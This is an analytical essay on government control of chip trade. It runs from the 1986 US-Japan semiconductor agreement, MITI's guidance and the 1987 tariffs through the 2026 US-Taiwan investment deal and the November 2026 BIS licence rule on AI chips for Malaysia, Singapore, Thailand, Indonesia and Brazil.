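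On the first condition, the panel pointed out that by April 1987 every Japanese chip maker must have known what its government had promised Washington. The companies also knew that Japan would suffer if the promise was not kept and that MITI had the data to identify anyone who sold below cost. This part of the reasoning is rather weak, because the harm would have fallen on Japan as a whole and the panel identified no penalty for any particular company. The panel conceded that these circumstances had not been enough to secure compliance, since some companies had carried on as before.

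The panel had better evidence on the second condition. Between September 1986 and January 1987, when the government's controls were looser, companies made and sold more chips than MITI later considered justified by real demand, which suggested that they would not have limited production and sales on their own. Japan had also told the panel that the system would collapse if manufacturers pursued their own profits and ignored MITI's concern. Japan meant this to show that companies saw a common interest in avoiding dumping, but it also implied that they needed the ministry to keep them from dumping.

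The most damaging evidence was a position paper that Japan had sent to Washington in April 1987. To show the Americans how hard it was trying, Japan described "recently-ordered production cut-backs" and said it had gone beyond its obligations. A year later the panel quoted the paper against Japan. Other governments that rely on informal pressure may face the same difficulty, because what they tell one partner as proof that the pressure is real can help another show that it is unlawful.

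In March 1988 the panel reported that Japan had broken Article XI. It did not base this on a finding that prices had risen, which would have been hard to establish because many other things affected prices. It also ruled that the licence delays of up to three months were themselves a violation. Japan then stopped monitoring prices in third countries, ending that part of the agreement about three years early.

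### Applying the test to China

China's internet regulator reportedly told technology companies to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Article XI covers imports as well as exports, so an informal instruction not to buy could violate it, but the panel's test is harder to apply to this case.

The first condition is probably met. The regulator oversees the online services these companies depend on, so they have good reason to avoid displeasing it even if it never issues a formal order.

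It is less certain that the companies stopped because of the regulator's instruction. Some had reportedly planned large orders, which suggests that the instruction changed their plans. But they had not finished testing, and a company may well cancel an order if the tests go badly. Because the regulator also told them to stop the tests, outsiders cannot know what they would have decided. In the Japanese case, by contrast, several months of looser control had shown what companies did when the government left them alone.

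A panel would also need proof that the instruction existed. Japan had described its guidance in writing, whereas China has not published an order. If the reports are accurate, the instruction would probably meet the test, but a complaining government might never be able to prove that it was given. It would have an easier case over the H200 chips that customs officers reportedly turned away, because stopping goods at the border is direct government action that does not depend on companies' cooperation. In either case, China could still invoke the treaty's national security exception.

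### The antitrust problem

When competing companies all cut production after a ministry asks them to, they may look like a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, can apply to agreements made abroad if the agreements are meant to affect the American market and do. Private parties who win a suit under the act receive three times their losses. A foreign company can defend itself by showing that its own government compelled it to act, but this defence is much weaker if the government only made a request.

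In earlier trade disputes, Japan had taken great care to keep its export limits within American antitrust law. When it limited car exports to the United States in 1981, MITI sent each manufacturer a directive setting a maximum number of cars, and said it would immediately introduce compulsory licensing if exports exceeded the limit. The Japanese government then asked the US Attorney General whether the arrangement was legal, and he advised that it was. Japan had used mandatory directives for televisions in 1977, and it backed its 1984 steel limits with a similar threat of licensing. Matsushita finds it ironic that Japan had to make its controls more coercive to satisfy laws designed to protect competition.

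Even companies that won could face years of litigation. In 1970 an American manufacturer sued Japanese television makers over an alleged cartel, and Zenith brought a similar claim in 1974. The Japanese firms had agreed on minimum export prices at MITI's direction, partly to avoid American trade action. In 1986, sixteen years after the first suit, the Supreme Court ruled that the evidence did not show a conspiracy to drive American firms out of business, but it sent the case back to a lower court.

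The US government was unlikely to bring such a case over export limits it had negotiated itself, but private companies and consumer groups had not agreed to anything and could still sue. Matsushita proposed that Congress exempt export limits negotiated between governments from triple damages and have courts presume them legal.

The chip cuts of 1987 lacked the protection that Japan had given its car makers. Matsushita noted that year that the government had no legal means to compel manufacturers to cut production and could only use guidance. Cuts made under guidance carried a risk under Japanese law too. In an oil cartel case that reached Japan's Supreme Court in 1984, the courts had shown that companies that jointly reduced output could break the country's Antimonopoly Law even if a ministry had guided them. MITI could ask each chip maker separately to follow its forecast, but the chip makers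 could not lawfully agree with one another on how much to produce. A committee where competitors discussed future supply made this distinction harder to maintain.

Japan's defence at GATT made the companies' position worse. The government insisted that it had not restricted exports because companies were free to ignore its guidance, but to defend themselves in an American court, the companies would have had to argue that they were not free to do so. The panel's decision would not necessarily have helped them, because it concerned whether the government had restricted trade, whereas an antitrust court would have asked whether each company had a choice. Some companies had resisted MITI's guidance for months, which would have suggested that they had one.

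Some evidence suggests that the guidance also taught companies to restrain competition by themselves. Flamm (1993) argues that when the Japanese government pressed chip makers to reduce exports in the early 1980s, it in effect approved an export cartel. *Flawed Policy*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of a later book by Flamm, summarises his argument that the 1986 agreement unintentionally encouraged another cartel, which MITI guided at first and the companies later ran privately. MITI became less active in the DRAM market from 1989, but American prices stayed well above the estimated minimums. Demand was also strong, so high prices alone do not prove collusion. EPROMs, by comparison, came under the same minimum prices, but American companies had never stopped making them, and their price did not surge in the same way.

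AI chips come from even fewer designers than DRAMs did, so the same problem could arise if a government informally asked Nvidia and AMD to limit their sales to a country. If the two companies agreed on volumes, a customer who paid more as a result could sue them, and they would struggle to show that the government had compelled them. They would be much safer under a licensing rule, because each company would be obeying the law separately.

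## Promising results that private companies must deliver

The 1986 agreement also dealt with what Japanese companies bought. American chip makers wanted to sell more in Japan, and in a secret letter the Japanese government wrote that foreign companies could reach slightly more than 20% of its market within five years. Reaching that share depended mainly on what private electronics firms chose to buy. Governments make similar promises today when they offer investment by private companies in return for lower tariffs.

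### Conduct and result

An obligation of conduct is a promise to take certain steps, and an obligation of result is a promise that a certain outcome will occur. In the usual examples, from French contract law, a doctor must treat a patient with proper care but does not promise a cure, whereas a haulier promises that the goods will arrive. A patient who stays ill has to show that the doctor was careless, but a customer whose goods disappear only has to show that they never arrived.

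If Malaysia promised the United States that it would inspect 50 data centres a year, it would take on an obligation of conduct, which it could meet even if smuggling continued. If it promised instead that no restricted chip would reach China from its territory, one successful smuggler would put it in breach, however hard its officials had worked.

The difference matters most when private companies have to produce the promised result, because the government is then accepting responsibility for the companies' decisions. Its partner may also gain nothing from the promise, since the companies might have done the same thing without it.

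### The secret letter

In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that within five years foreign-owned companies would supply "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the chips sold in Japan. Japan adds that it thinks this is possible and would welcome it, but the letter does not oblige Japan to deliver 20%. The expectation is the U.S. industry's, and under the letter, meeting it depends on competition, foreign companies' efforts to sell, Japanese users' efforts to buy, and both governments.

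In the next paragraph, Japan does promise that it "will encourage" its companies to buy more foreign chips, by setting up an organisation to help foreign firms sell and by promoting long-term relationships between buyers and suppliers. This is a loose obligation of conduct, since the letter does not specify how much encouragement is enough.

American officials believed they had obtained more than this. In January 1994 Ed Lincoln, an adviser to the US ambassador in Tokyo, recorded their account in a note filed with the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Your Request concerning MITI's Claimed Sales Data for Japanese Supercomputers* (1993). The American industry had claimed that it would hold 30% of an open Japanese market. A US negotiator thought that too ambitious and told MITI the figure should be at least 20%. MITI's negotiator, Makoto Kuroda, repeatedly said the ministry would "take care of the problem",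 but MITI then refused to put a binding promise in writing. Lincoln was repeating what a former American trade official had told him more than seven years after the events, so this is only one side's recollection.

Secrecy made the misunderstanding worse. In April 1987 GAO told a senator that the agreement specified neither a market share nor particular actions by the Japanese government, which made it hard to show whether Japan was complying. GAO explained that the administration had a policy against market share deals. Because the figure was in a secret letter, neither government had to defend it in public, but they had also never publicly agreed on what it meant.

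By 1991 the United States openly maintained that Japan had guaranteed the 20%, while Japan insisted it had only agreed to support an American goal (Bartl 1992, *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*). The text better supports Japan's reading. But if Lincoln's account is right, Japan's negotiator had encouraged the Americans to expect a result, and they acted on that expectation when they imposed tariffs in 1987. Lincoln noted that MITI had since become very wary of even hinting that it could change the market through guidance.

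### How the share grew

The 1986 agreement gave no formula for calculating the share, so each government used one that suited its case. Tech Monitor reported that shortly before the agreement expired in 1991, the foreign share was 13.1% by the American formula and 17.9% by the Japanese one. Japan could therefore argue that it had nearly reached the goal, and the Americans that it was only about two thirds of the way there.

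The 1991 agreement eased the dispute over measuring foreign market share but did not quite end it. The United States would add up foreign companies' sales, and MITI would measure the whole market. Japan also kept its own formula, which included chips that American companies made in Japan for their own use and chips that Japanese companies made for sale under American brands. In late 1991 the foreign share was a little over 14% by the first method and 16.2% by Japan's formula.

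By the American count, the foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from 8.5% in 1986 to 14.4% at the end of 1991, with most of the increase after 1988. Bartl thought it unlikely to reach 20% by the end of 1992. It reached 20.2% in the last quarter of that year, "contrary to virtually all expectations", according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996). The share then fluctuated before rising to 30.6% in 1996, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Economic Review* (1996).

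### The figure in 1991 and 1996

Japan at first did not want a figure in the new agreement, but it accepted one in 1991 in return for the United States lifting the tariffs that remained from 1987. In the new text, Japan again recognised the American industry's expectation, which was now more than 20% by the end of 1992. The two governments added that this was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor" (quoted in Johnson, 1996, *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*).

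Plainer wording changed expectations less than it should have. The Los Angeles Times article *Japan Agrees to Open Market to U.S. Chips* (1991) reported that the agreement formally called for giving foreign chip makers at least 20% of the Japanese market. The following spring, Bartl records, the chairman of the Semiconductor Industry Association said, "We're supposed to have 20% by year's end or dire things will happen." The agreement contained no sanctions, but the United States could still have imposed tariffs under its own trade law. Bartl doubted that tariffs would gain the United States much, since American computer makers relied on Japanese parts.

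By 1996 the foreign share was well above the target, and Japan used this as a reason to end the arrangement. *THE JAPAN-U.S. SEMICONDUCTOR ARRENGEMENT*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, declared that the arrangement's role "has been fully accomplished". Washington wanted some government involvement to continue in case the share fell again. The agreement of 2 August 1996 had no market share target. It handed data collection to the two countries' industry associations, whose reports still covered foreign companies' market shares, according to Semiconductor Digest. The governments had to meet at least once a year to discuss the reports, but observers cited by the U.S. International Trade Commission pointed out that the agreement gave the governments no power to act on what they learned.

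### Why the share rose

MITI had no legal power to make companies buy foreign chips. It surveyed their purchasing plans and urged them to buy more, with little success at first. But by mid-1989 Japan's five largest electronics firms were buying 20% of their chips from foreign suppliers, while the share for the whole market was still below 14%. These large exporters were among the companies most exposed to American tariffs and easiest for MITI to reach. Subcontractors, which used many of the chips, were harder to influence. By April 1992, 83 major users had given MITI plans describing which chips they needed and how they bought them.

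One would expect this pattern if official pressure worked. American officials credited the 1987 tariffs in particular, noting that the foreign share began to rise only after them. Tech Monitor reported that the Japanese privately agreed that foreign companies would not have reached 13.1% without the agreement. This evidence is not conclusive, because the largest firms also made the most computers and may simply have had more use for American chips.

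American companies were also trying harder. They opened 60 sales, development and testing centres in Japan and formed joint ventures with Japanese firms. Johnson, who wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, believes that such partnerships were the main cause. He counts fewer than a dozen in 1991 and more than three dozen in 1994. But he also writes that the 1991 agreement set off an "avalanche" of partnerships by promoting long-term relationships and easing companies' fears of antitrust suits, so even by his account the agreement deserves part of the credit. Bartl also argues that the 1986 agreement gave American firms the confidence to invest in Japan.

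The third explanation is that Japanese buyers began to want the chips that Americans made best, such as microprocessors. Irwin finds little evidence that this explains the increase up to 1992, which he attributes mainly to MITI's pressure and the greater presence of American firms. Changing demand is a more plausible cause of the growth after 1992. In a March 1996 paper kept with the same U.S. Embassy in Tokyo documents, the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan noted that Japanese firms were moving production of cheap consumer goods abroad. Those goods contained few foreign chips, so moving them raised the foreign share of chips used in the production that remained in Japan.

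An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that of every 100 chips sold in Japan, consumer electronics firms buy 40 and other firms buy 60. Consumer electronics firms buy 5% of their chips from foreign suppliers, and the other firms buy 20% of theirs from them. Foreign suppliers then sell 2 + 12 = 14 chips, a share of 14%. If half of consumer electronics production leaves the country, they sell 1 + 12 = 13 chips out of 80, so their share rises to just over 16% even though they sell fewer chips.

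Pressure from MITI therefore probably helped foreign suppliers reach 20%, but it cannot explain the whole increase. If the share had stopped at 18%, the same uncertainty would have made it hard to tell whether MITI, the buyers or the American suppliers were to blame.

### For and against numerical targets

The main advantage of a target is that outsiders can check it. Some trade experts told GAO that Japan would comply only if the agreement set specific numbers, and Japan's early efforts to help foreign sellers support this view. MITI set up the sales organisation it had promised, but American companies complained that their Japanese competitors were helping to set its quality standards, and by April 1987 no member of the Semiconductor Industry Association had joined. Japan could say that it had kept its promise, even though the organisation had achieved very little. A market share figure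 would have made this failure visible.

A numerical target can also create the wrong incentives. Other experts told GAO that American companies would have less reason to compete if a government assured them of a market share. A ministry that has to deliver 20% may press buyers to divide their orders between suppliers, which can turn the target into a quota. Irwin notes that critics saw the 20% target as a step towards cartels and government-managed trade. The target also gave MITI a reason to interfere more in company purchasing, although the Americans had originally complained about its interference.

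Johnson objects that a low market share does not prove that a market is closed. In the mid-1990s, Japanese companies held 33% of the microprocessor market outside North America but only 6% within it. By the reasoning behind the 20% figure, Japan could have accused the United States of keeping its products out.

Lincoln favoured a compromise. He doubted that market share targets were wise or achievable, but he wanted the United States to be ready to retaliate if Japan failed to carry out procedural promises in good faith. This would make a government answerable only for what it could control. It would work best if the promised steps were specific enough to check, such as a published purchasing procedure or a set number of inspections, and if both sides had reason to think the steps would help.

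### Investment in return for lower tariffs

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan reached a deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. The United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and give favourable treatment to chip makers that build there, as Hunnicutt reported in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*.

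Taiwan's government can issue the credit guarantees itself, but private companies have to make the investments. The government owns only about 6% of TSMC, the largest of these companies, and TSMC said that its decisions depend on market conditions and customers' needs, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*.

The deal partly avoids this problem by offering the reward to each company. While a company is building an American plant, it can import chips from Taiwan free of any new chip tariff, up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity. Once the plant is running, the limit falls to 1.5 times its actual output. Chips above the limit would still get a preferential rate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026).

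Suppose a company has a share s of its capacity in the United States, the rest in Taiwan, and all its plants running fully. It could import everything it makes in Taiwan without paying the new tariff if

1.5s ≥ 1 − s

which means that s must be at least 0.4. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein reached the same 40% figure for TSMC. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also named 40% as his goal, but for the whole of Taiwan's chip supply chain. TSMC's existing plans were much smaller. They would put 30% of its most advanced capacity in the United States by the early 2030s, which the Financial Times put at about 10% of its current total capacity.

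Lutnick's 40% figure could cause the same sort of quarrel as the 20% figure did in 1986. He described it as the objective, while Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the deal was "not supply-chain relocation". She also said the $250 billion reflected companies' existing expansion plans. If so, the investment promise required little beyond what the companies already planned, and meeting it would not show that the deal had changed their behaviour.

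The total also depends on the baseline, because Lutnick included $100 billion that TSMC had committed in 2025. In July 2026 TSMC added another $100 billion, bringing its U.S. total to $265 billion, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited the January deal. In September Taiwan's economics ministry said that $20 billion, on top of an earlier $35 billion, would come mainly from chip companies, their suppliers and AI server businesses, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026). If none of these sums overlap, they come to $255 billion with the 2025 commitment and $155 billion without it. Both totals count announced investments, and companies may take years to spend the money or may change their plans.

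Lutnick said that companies that did not build in the United States would probably face a 100% tariff on their chips. It is less clear what would happen to the 15% rate on Taiwan's other exports if the companies together invested less than $250 billion. Those exporters could face higher tariffs because of decisions made at TSMC.

Japan and South Korea made larger pledges in 2025, of $550 billion and $350 billion, also in return for 15% tariffs. Their governments can do more to deliver the money because much of it is to come from state-backed lenders and funds. Under Japan's memorandum, the US president selects projects and Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the funds. Japan may refuse, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. South Korea's pledge is $200 billion in cash, at no more than $20 billion a year, and $150 billion for shipbuilding. It needed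 new legislation, and in January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise the country's tariff to 25% because its parliament had not yet passed it.

The United States has not settled its side of the bargain with Taiwan either. In July it announced a 10% tariff on some Taiwanese products, and Cheng said the final rate would depend on an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). In November Trump proposed maximum rates of 20% to 40% for 14 trading partners. His trade office said it intended to respect lower limits in existing deals, and Taiwan said it was confident of keeping its 15%, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. The United States had still not announced the separate tariff on chips, although TSMC was building factories partly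 to earn an exemption from it.

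## Penalising a country for what its firms do

Taiwan's other exporters may be penalised for TSMC's decisions because the January 2026 deal left unclear whether they can be. Some penalties deliberately target a whole country. A state that cannot act directly against a foreign firm puts a tariff or a licence requirement on the firm's country and expects the government there to make the firm comply. The United States did this to Japan over memory chips in 1987, and in November 2026 it threatened to do the same to countries that let companies evade its controls on AI chips.

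### The argument for a country penalty

The argument has four premises:

- the government can influence the firms;
- the penalty will move it to do so;
- the penalising state has measured the breach correctly;
- the harm to everyone else is acceptable.

A government can influence firms without legal power to command them. It can pass a new law, hold back permits or subsidies, or ask, as MITI did. But a penalty does not give a government inspectors or customs data, and it may cost a weak government money that it could have spent on them. Influence also depends on the kind of firm, because a ministry can telephone five large chip makers but not smugglers who register a new company after every shipment.

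A penalty will persuade a government to act only if it would hurt the government more than acting would. Malaysia approved data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Driving away Chinese tenants would put some of that data centre and cloud investment at risk. Giving in to a foreign threat can also be unpopular, and some governments retaliate instead.

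Firms may not comply even if their government wants them to. Suppose ten chip makers each gain $5 million a year by selling below an agreed price, and another state threatens a penalty that will cost each of them $10 million if the cheap sales continue. If all ten stop, each avoids a net loss of $5 million. But a firm that stops while the others carry on gives up its $5 million and still pays the $10 million, so no firm wants to stop first. A ministry with no power to order any of them can still solve this by convincing each firm that the others will stop too. The solution lasts only if cheating by a single firm would trigger the penalty for all ten. If the other state looks at average prices, one firm can start selling cheaply again, probably without triggering the penalty.

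The breach is hard to measure because foreign officials mostly see prices, invoices and trade statistics. In the third quarter of 2024, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but goods physically shipped there accounted for less than 1%, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. An estimate based on invoices would therefore have overstated the number of chips that could be diverted from Singapore by a factor of more than twenty.

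Penalties on countries also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Defenders can argue that this harm makes the penalty work, because innocent exporters will complain to their own government, which listens to them more than to a foreign government. But the exporters may have little influence, and the penalty also hurts importers in the state that imposes it. If lawful buyers suffer however well their government behaves, the penalty gives that government no reason to behave well.

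### The tariffs of April 1987

President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on 27 March 1987, and they took effect on 17 April. They applied to Japanese goods worth about $300 million a year and were high enough to price most of them out of the American market. In *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement*, Reagan blamed "Japan's inability to enforce" the 1986 agreement, which is an odd reason to punish a government. GAO was less sure that Japan was unable to enforce it, and wrote in April that the figures on foreign sales in Japan raised doubts about MITI's determination as well as its ability to influence chip buyers.

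The Commerce Department calculated that Japanese companies were selling DRAMs in third countries at 59.4% of fair value and EPROMs at 63.6%. Fair value covered a company's full costs, including its factories, plus a profit. Memory chips become much cheaper to make as a factory gains experience, so a company may sensibly charge less than full cost at first and earn the money back later. The percentages showed that companies were selling below the agreed formula, which was what the agreement covered, but did not prove that anyone was trying to ruin American competitors.

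The evidence on access to the Japanese market was much weaker, because the agreement set no way to measure it. According to GAO, Japan had promised gradual and steady improvement over five years, but Reagan acted less than seven months after the signing, saying that American sales in Japan had not improved. Even so, the tariffs he tied to access covered more trade (about $165 million) than those he tied to dumping (about $135 million).

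The tariffs covered some desktop and portable computers, some colour televisions, and power tools. American chip users had told GAO that they would support sanctions that fell on the companies selling below cost and did not put American users at a disadvantage. A tariff on chips would have hurt those users. Computers and televisions were a reasonable choice, because Toshiba, NEC and Hitachi made them as well as chips. Power tools were harder to justify. Makita, one of Japan's main power tool exporters, did not make memory chips and had no control over DRAM prices in Hong Kong. Still, the tariffs covered less than half of 1% of Japan's exports to the United States.

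Reagan lifted the tariffs tied to dumping, which covered $135 million of goods, in two stages. On 8 June 1987 he removed them on $51 million of goods because DRAM prices in third countries had risen towards fair value. On 4 November he removed them on the other $84 million, after his officials concluded that the dumping had stopped. The United States kept the tariffs tied to market access until the new agreement of August 1991, and gave them up before foreign companies had reached 20% of the Japanese market.

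### Whether the tariffs helped MITI

Irwin believes the tariffs helped MITI by showing chip makers why they should listen to it. The example of the ten firms suggests how this could have worked. Before the tariffs, a company that raised its prices lost sales to rivals that did not. Afterwards, every large electronics company knew that the others could also lose American sales of computers or televisions, and MITI was asking them all to act at the same time.

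The order of events partly supports Irwin. Companies had largely ignored six months of requests about prices. MITI also pressed chip buyers harder. According to GATT's panel report, MITI's minister met the ten largest users in March and May 1987, and a senior official wrote to major users again in July. But some of the pressure came before the tariffs. MITI had announced its March production cuts to head off the tariffs, and Reagan acknowledged that Japan had announced several steps "in recent days", so the threat of tariffs may have done as much as the tariffs themselves.

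The American arguments to the GATT panel are another reason to be careful about crediting the tariffs with the rise in chip prices. When the Europeans blamed MITI for the rise, the United States answered that prices also depended on demand for computers, exchange rates, the timing of contracts and the age of each type of chip. Any of these could have raised prices without the tariffs.

The tariffs seem to have done less for market access. They stayed in force for four years, yet most of the increase in the foreign share came after 1988. A company can cut its DRAM output within weeks but may need years to design a foreign chip into a new product, so the tariffs may still have helped, but the delay makes their effect hard to separate from that of other changes. Irwin's claim is plausible for prices, which changed quickly after the companies had been resisting, but weaker for access.

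### Toshiba and Kongsberg

While the chip tariffs were in force, Toshiba was at the centre of a second dispute with Washington. In the early 1980s its subsidiary Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four very large milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could move along nine axes at once, which let them cut complex ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. COCOM, the Western arrangement on sensitive exports, did not allow such sales, so Toshiba Machine described the machines as simpler equipment in its licence application, which MITI approved.

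An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM at the end of 1985. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The US government kept pressing, and by the spring of 1987 Japan and Norway had confirmed the sale. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, which were harder to track. Sceptics pointed out that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

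Congress penalised the companies rather than their countries. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of all Toshiba products for at least two years. American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against this, and the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 was narrower. For three years it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg Trading, the subsidiary that had handled the Norwegian side. It also barred the US government from buying from either company or its parent, with exceptions for spare parts and some defence needs.

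Both governments tightened their laws before the United States imposed sanctions. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, allowed MITI to stop an offender's exports for up to three years instead of one, and hired more licensing staff. The revised law took effect on 10 November 1987. Norway closed Kongsberg Trading and passed a new export control act that December. MITI had already banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Toshiba's chairman and president had resigned the day after the Senate vote.

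Threatening two firms therefore led to national reforms more clearly than the chip tariffs did. One reason is that Toshiba Machine had broken Japanese law by lying on its application, so Japan could punish the company at once and then fix the weakness the lie had exposed. A chip maker that sold DRAMs cheaply and reported the price honestly had committed no offence. Toshiba Machine's breach was also much easier to prove, since it depended on whether the machines were in a Leningrad shipyard.

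Punishing named firms has its own problems. Norwegian investigators found that other Western European companies had sold the Soviet Union machine tools with Kongsberg controls, but Congress did not punish those companies. The threat to punish Toshiba also alarmed its American customers, much as a tariff would have. Longer prison sentences in law do not show that illegal exports fell afterwards.

### The licence requirement of November 2026

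Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The stated reason is that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A separate part of the rule covers data centres, wherever they are, that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

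The United States imposed the requirement in response to a risk and does not accuse the five governments of breaking a promise. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the rule, Washington included Brazil because its data centres are growing quickly and the Chinese company Huawei runs cloud services there. The United States does not claim that Brazil deliberately diverted chips to China. The difference may not matter to a Brazilian company waiting for a licence, but it affects what Brazil can do to get off the list, because a government can stop tolerating smugglers more easily than it can stop its data centre industry from growing.

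BIS decides applications case by case, considering the effect on American security, how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement (The National Law Review, 2026). A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on what Malaysian customs officers do. This gives the company a reason to press its government for better controls, though the incentive would be clearer if companies knew how much each factor counted.

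BIS does not presume approval when a buyer in Singapore needs a licence, but it now does for several countries that the United States might be expected to trust less. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS will presume approval for most other countries that need a licence, except those under an arms embargo, and for the United Arab Emirates, whose status improved under a separate rule in July.

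The requirement does not apply if the final user is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent company. The exporter must instead report its sales to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Each report must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will learn from these reports where chips go at the time of sale, but not whether they are still there a year later.

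The exemption spares the Malaysian and Brazilian data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and puts most of the burden on their local competitors. ABES, a Brazilian software association, told Exame that this could make competition unequal. The exemption is defensible because the US government can investigate and fine an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. But it also turns a rule about smuggling into a commercial advantage for American companies, and host governments may suspect that this was partly the intention.

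The rule affected lawful buyers within days. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build for data centres, fell by nearly 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* says that Nvidia then reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other partners not to deliver AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. If that report is right, the rule temporarily blocked buyers that BIS might well have approved.

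The cost to a whole economy looks much smaller. In its worst case, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that six months of disruption to data centres, together with delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction, could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The economy had just grown by 5.5% in a year, so the government could tolerate such a loss. If the licence requirement persuades the Malaysian government to act, it will probably be because of pressure from data centre investors.

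BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with stronger penalties: import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily stop exports to them. Import restrictions, the method used in 1987, would again hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI chips. Restrictions on Malaysian imports would also hurt American companies, since Malaysia tests and packages an estimated 13% of the world's chips.

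The word "tolerate" suggests a test of the government's conduct. A country should pass if its customs officers pursue the smugglers operating there, and fail if it knows about the smuggling and ignores it. BIS would have to judge whether a government was unwilling to act or merely unable to, and the first replies from the five countries show how difficult that could be.

### How the host governments replied

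Singapore offered to help with US chip export controls but refused responsibility for enforcing them. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He said Singapore did not want companies to use it to get round those controls, and was working on a way for the United States to do its own enforcement there. Wong was mainly describing what his government is willing to do. He also said it knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their advanced chips, so it has much of the information it would need for enforcement. It lacks full information about chips that companies buy through Singapore and ship directly to other countries.

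If accused of tolerating evasion, Singapore can also reasonably argue that Washington has made cooperation harder. Its police and customs began to investigate several companies in February 2025, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. That June, Singapore helped BIS inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. But Singapore got very little help when it asked the American server builder Supermicro for it, the country's digital minister said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Wong said that the US government had not supplied everything Singapore asked for either.

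Malaysia was more willing to accept American rules but knew less about its own market. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American regulations, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. He said he had seen no documents showing that data centre tenants had re-exported chips, and he wanted shipping manifests before accusing anyone. On 1 December he told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

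Johari's ignorance may be genuine. Malaysia required no licence to import AI chips and did not make data centres disclose their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. But the government chose those rules, and they suited an industry in which Chinese customers were thought to use about half of the capacity. The disclosure duty that Johari announced in November will cover only chips under US controls, and the draft law on data centres is not due in parliament until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The United States could test Malaysia's sincerity sooner by sharing the buyers' names from its monthly reports and licence applications, since Malaysia could then no longer blame a lack of information if it did nothing.

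Malaysia may also have promised more than its ministers' statements suggest. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* notes that the country's trade agreement with the United States has an article on alignment with American export controls. An opposition MP worried that another part of the agreement could force Malaysia to join American sanctions on China, its largest trading partner. The trade ministry had said that Malaysia would need to act only on concerns it shared. A tariff imposed to enforce the agreement would strengthen the opposition's argument, even if it also frightened the government.

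Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export them. She also warned that new projects might not be finished if Washington refused them chips. Brazil set up a task force under two ministers to measure the rule's effects, and stressed that the rule required authorisation and was not a ban. China, whose companies the measures were aimed at, called them economic coercion and said it would defend its interests. A host government that tightens its controls to satisfy Washington therefore also has to consider how China might respond.

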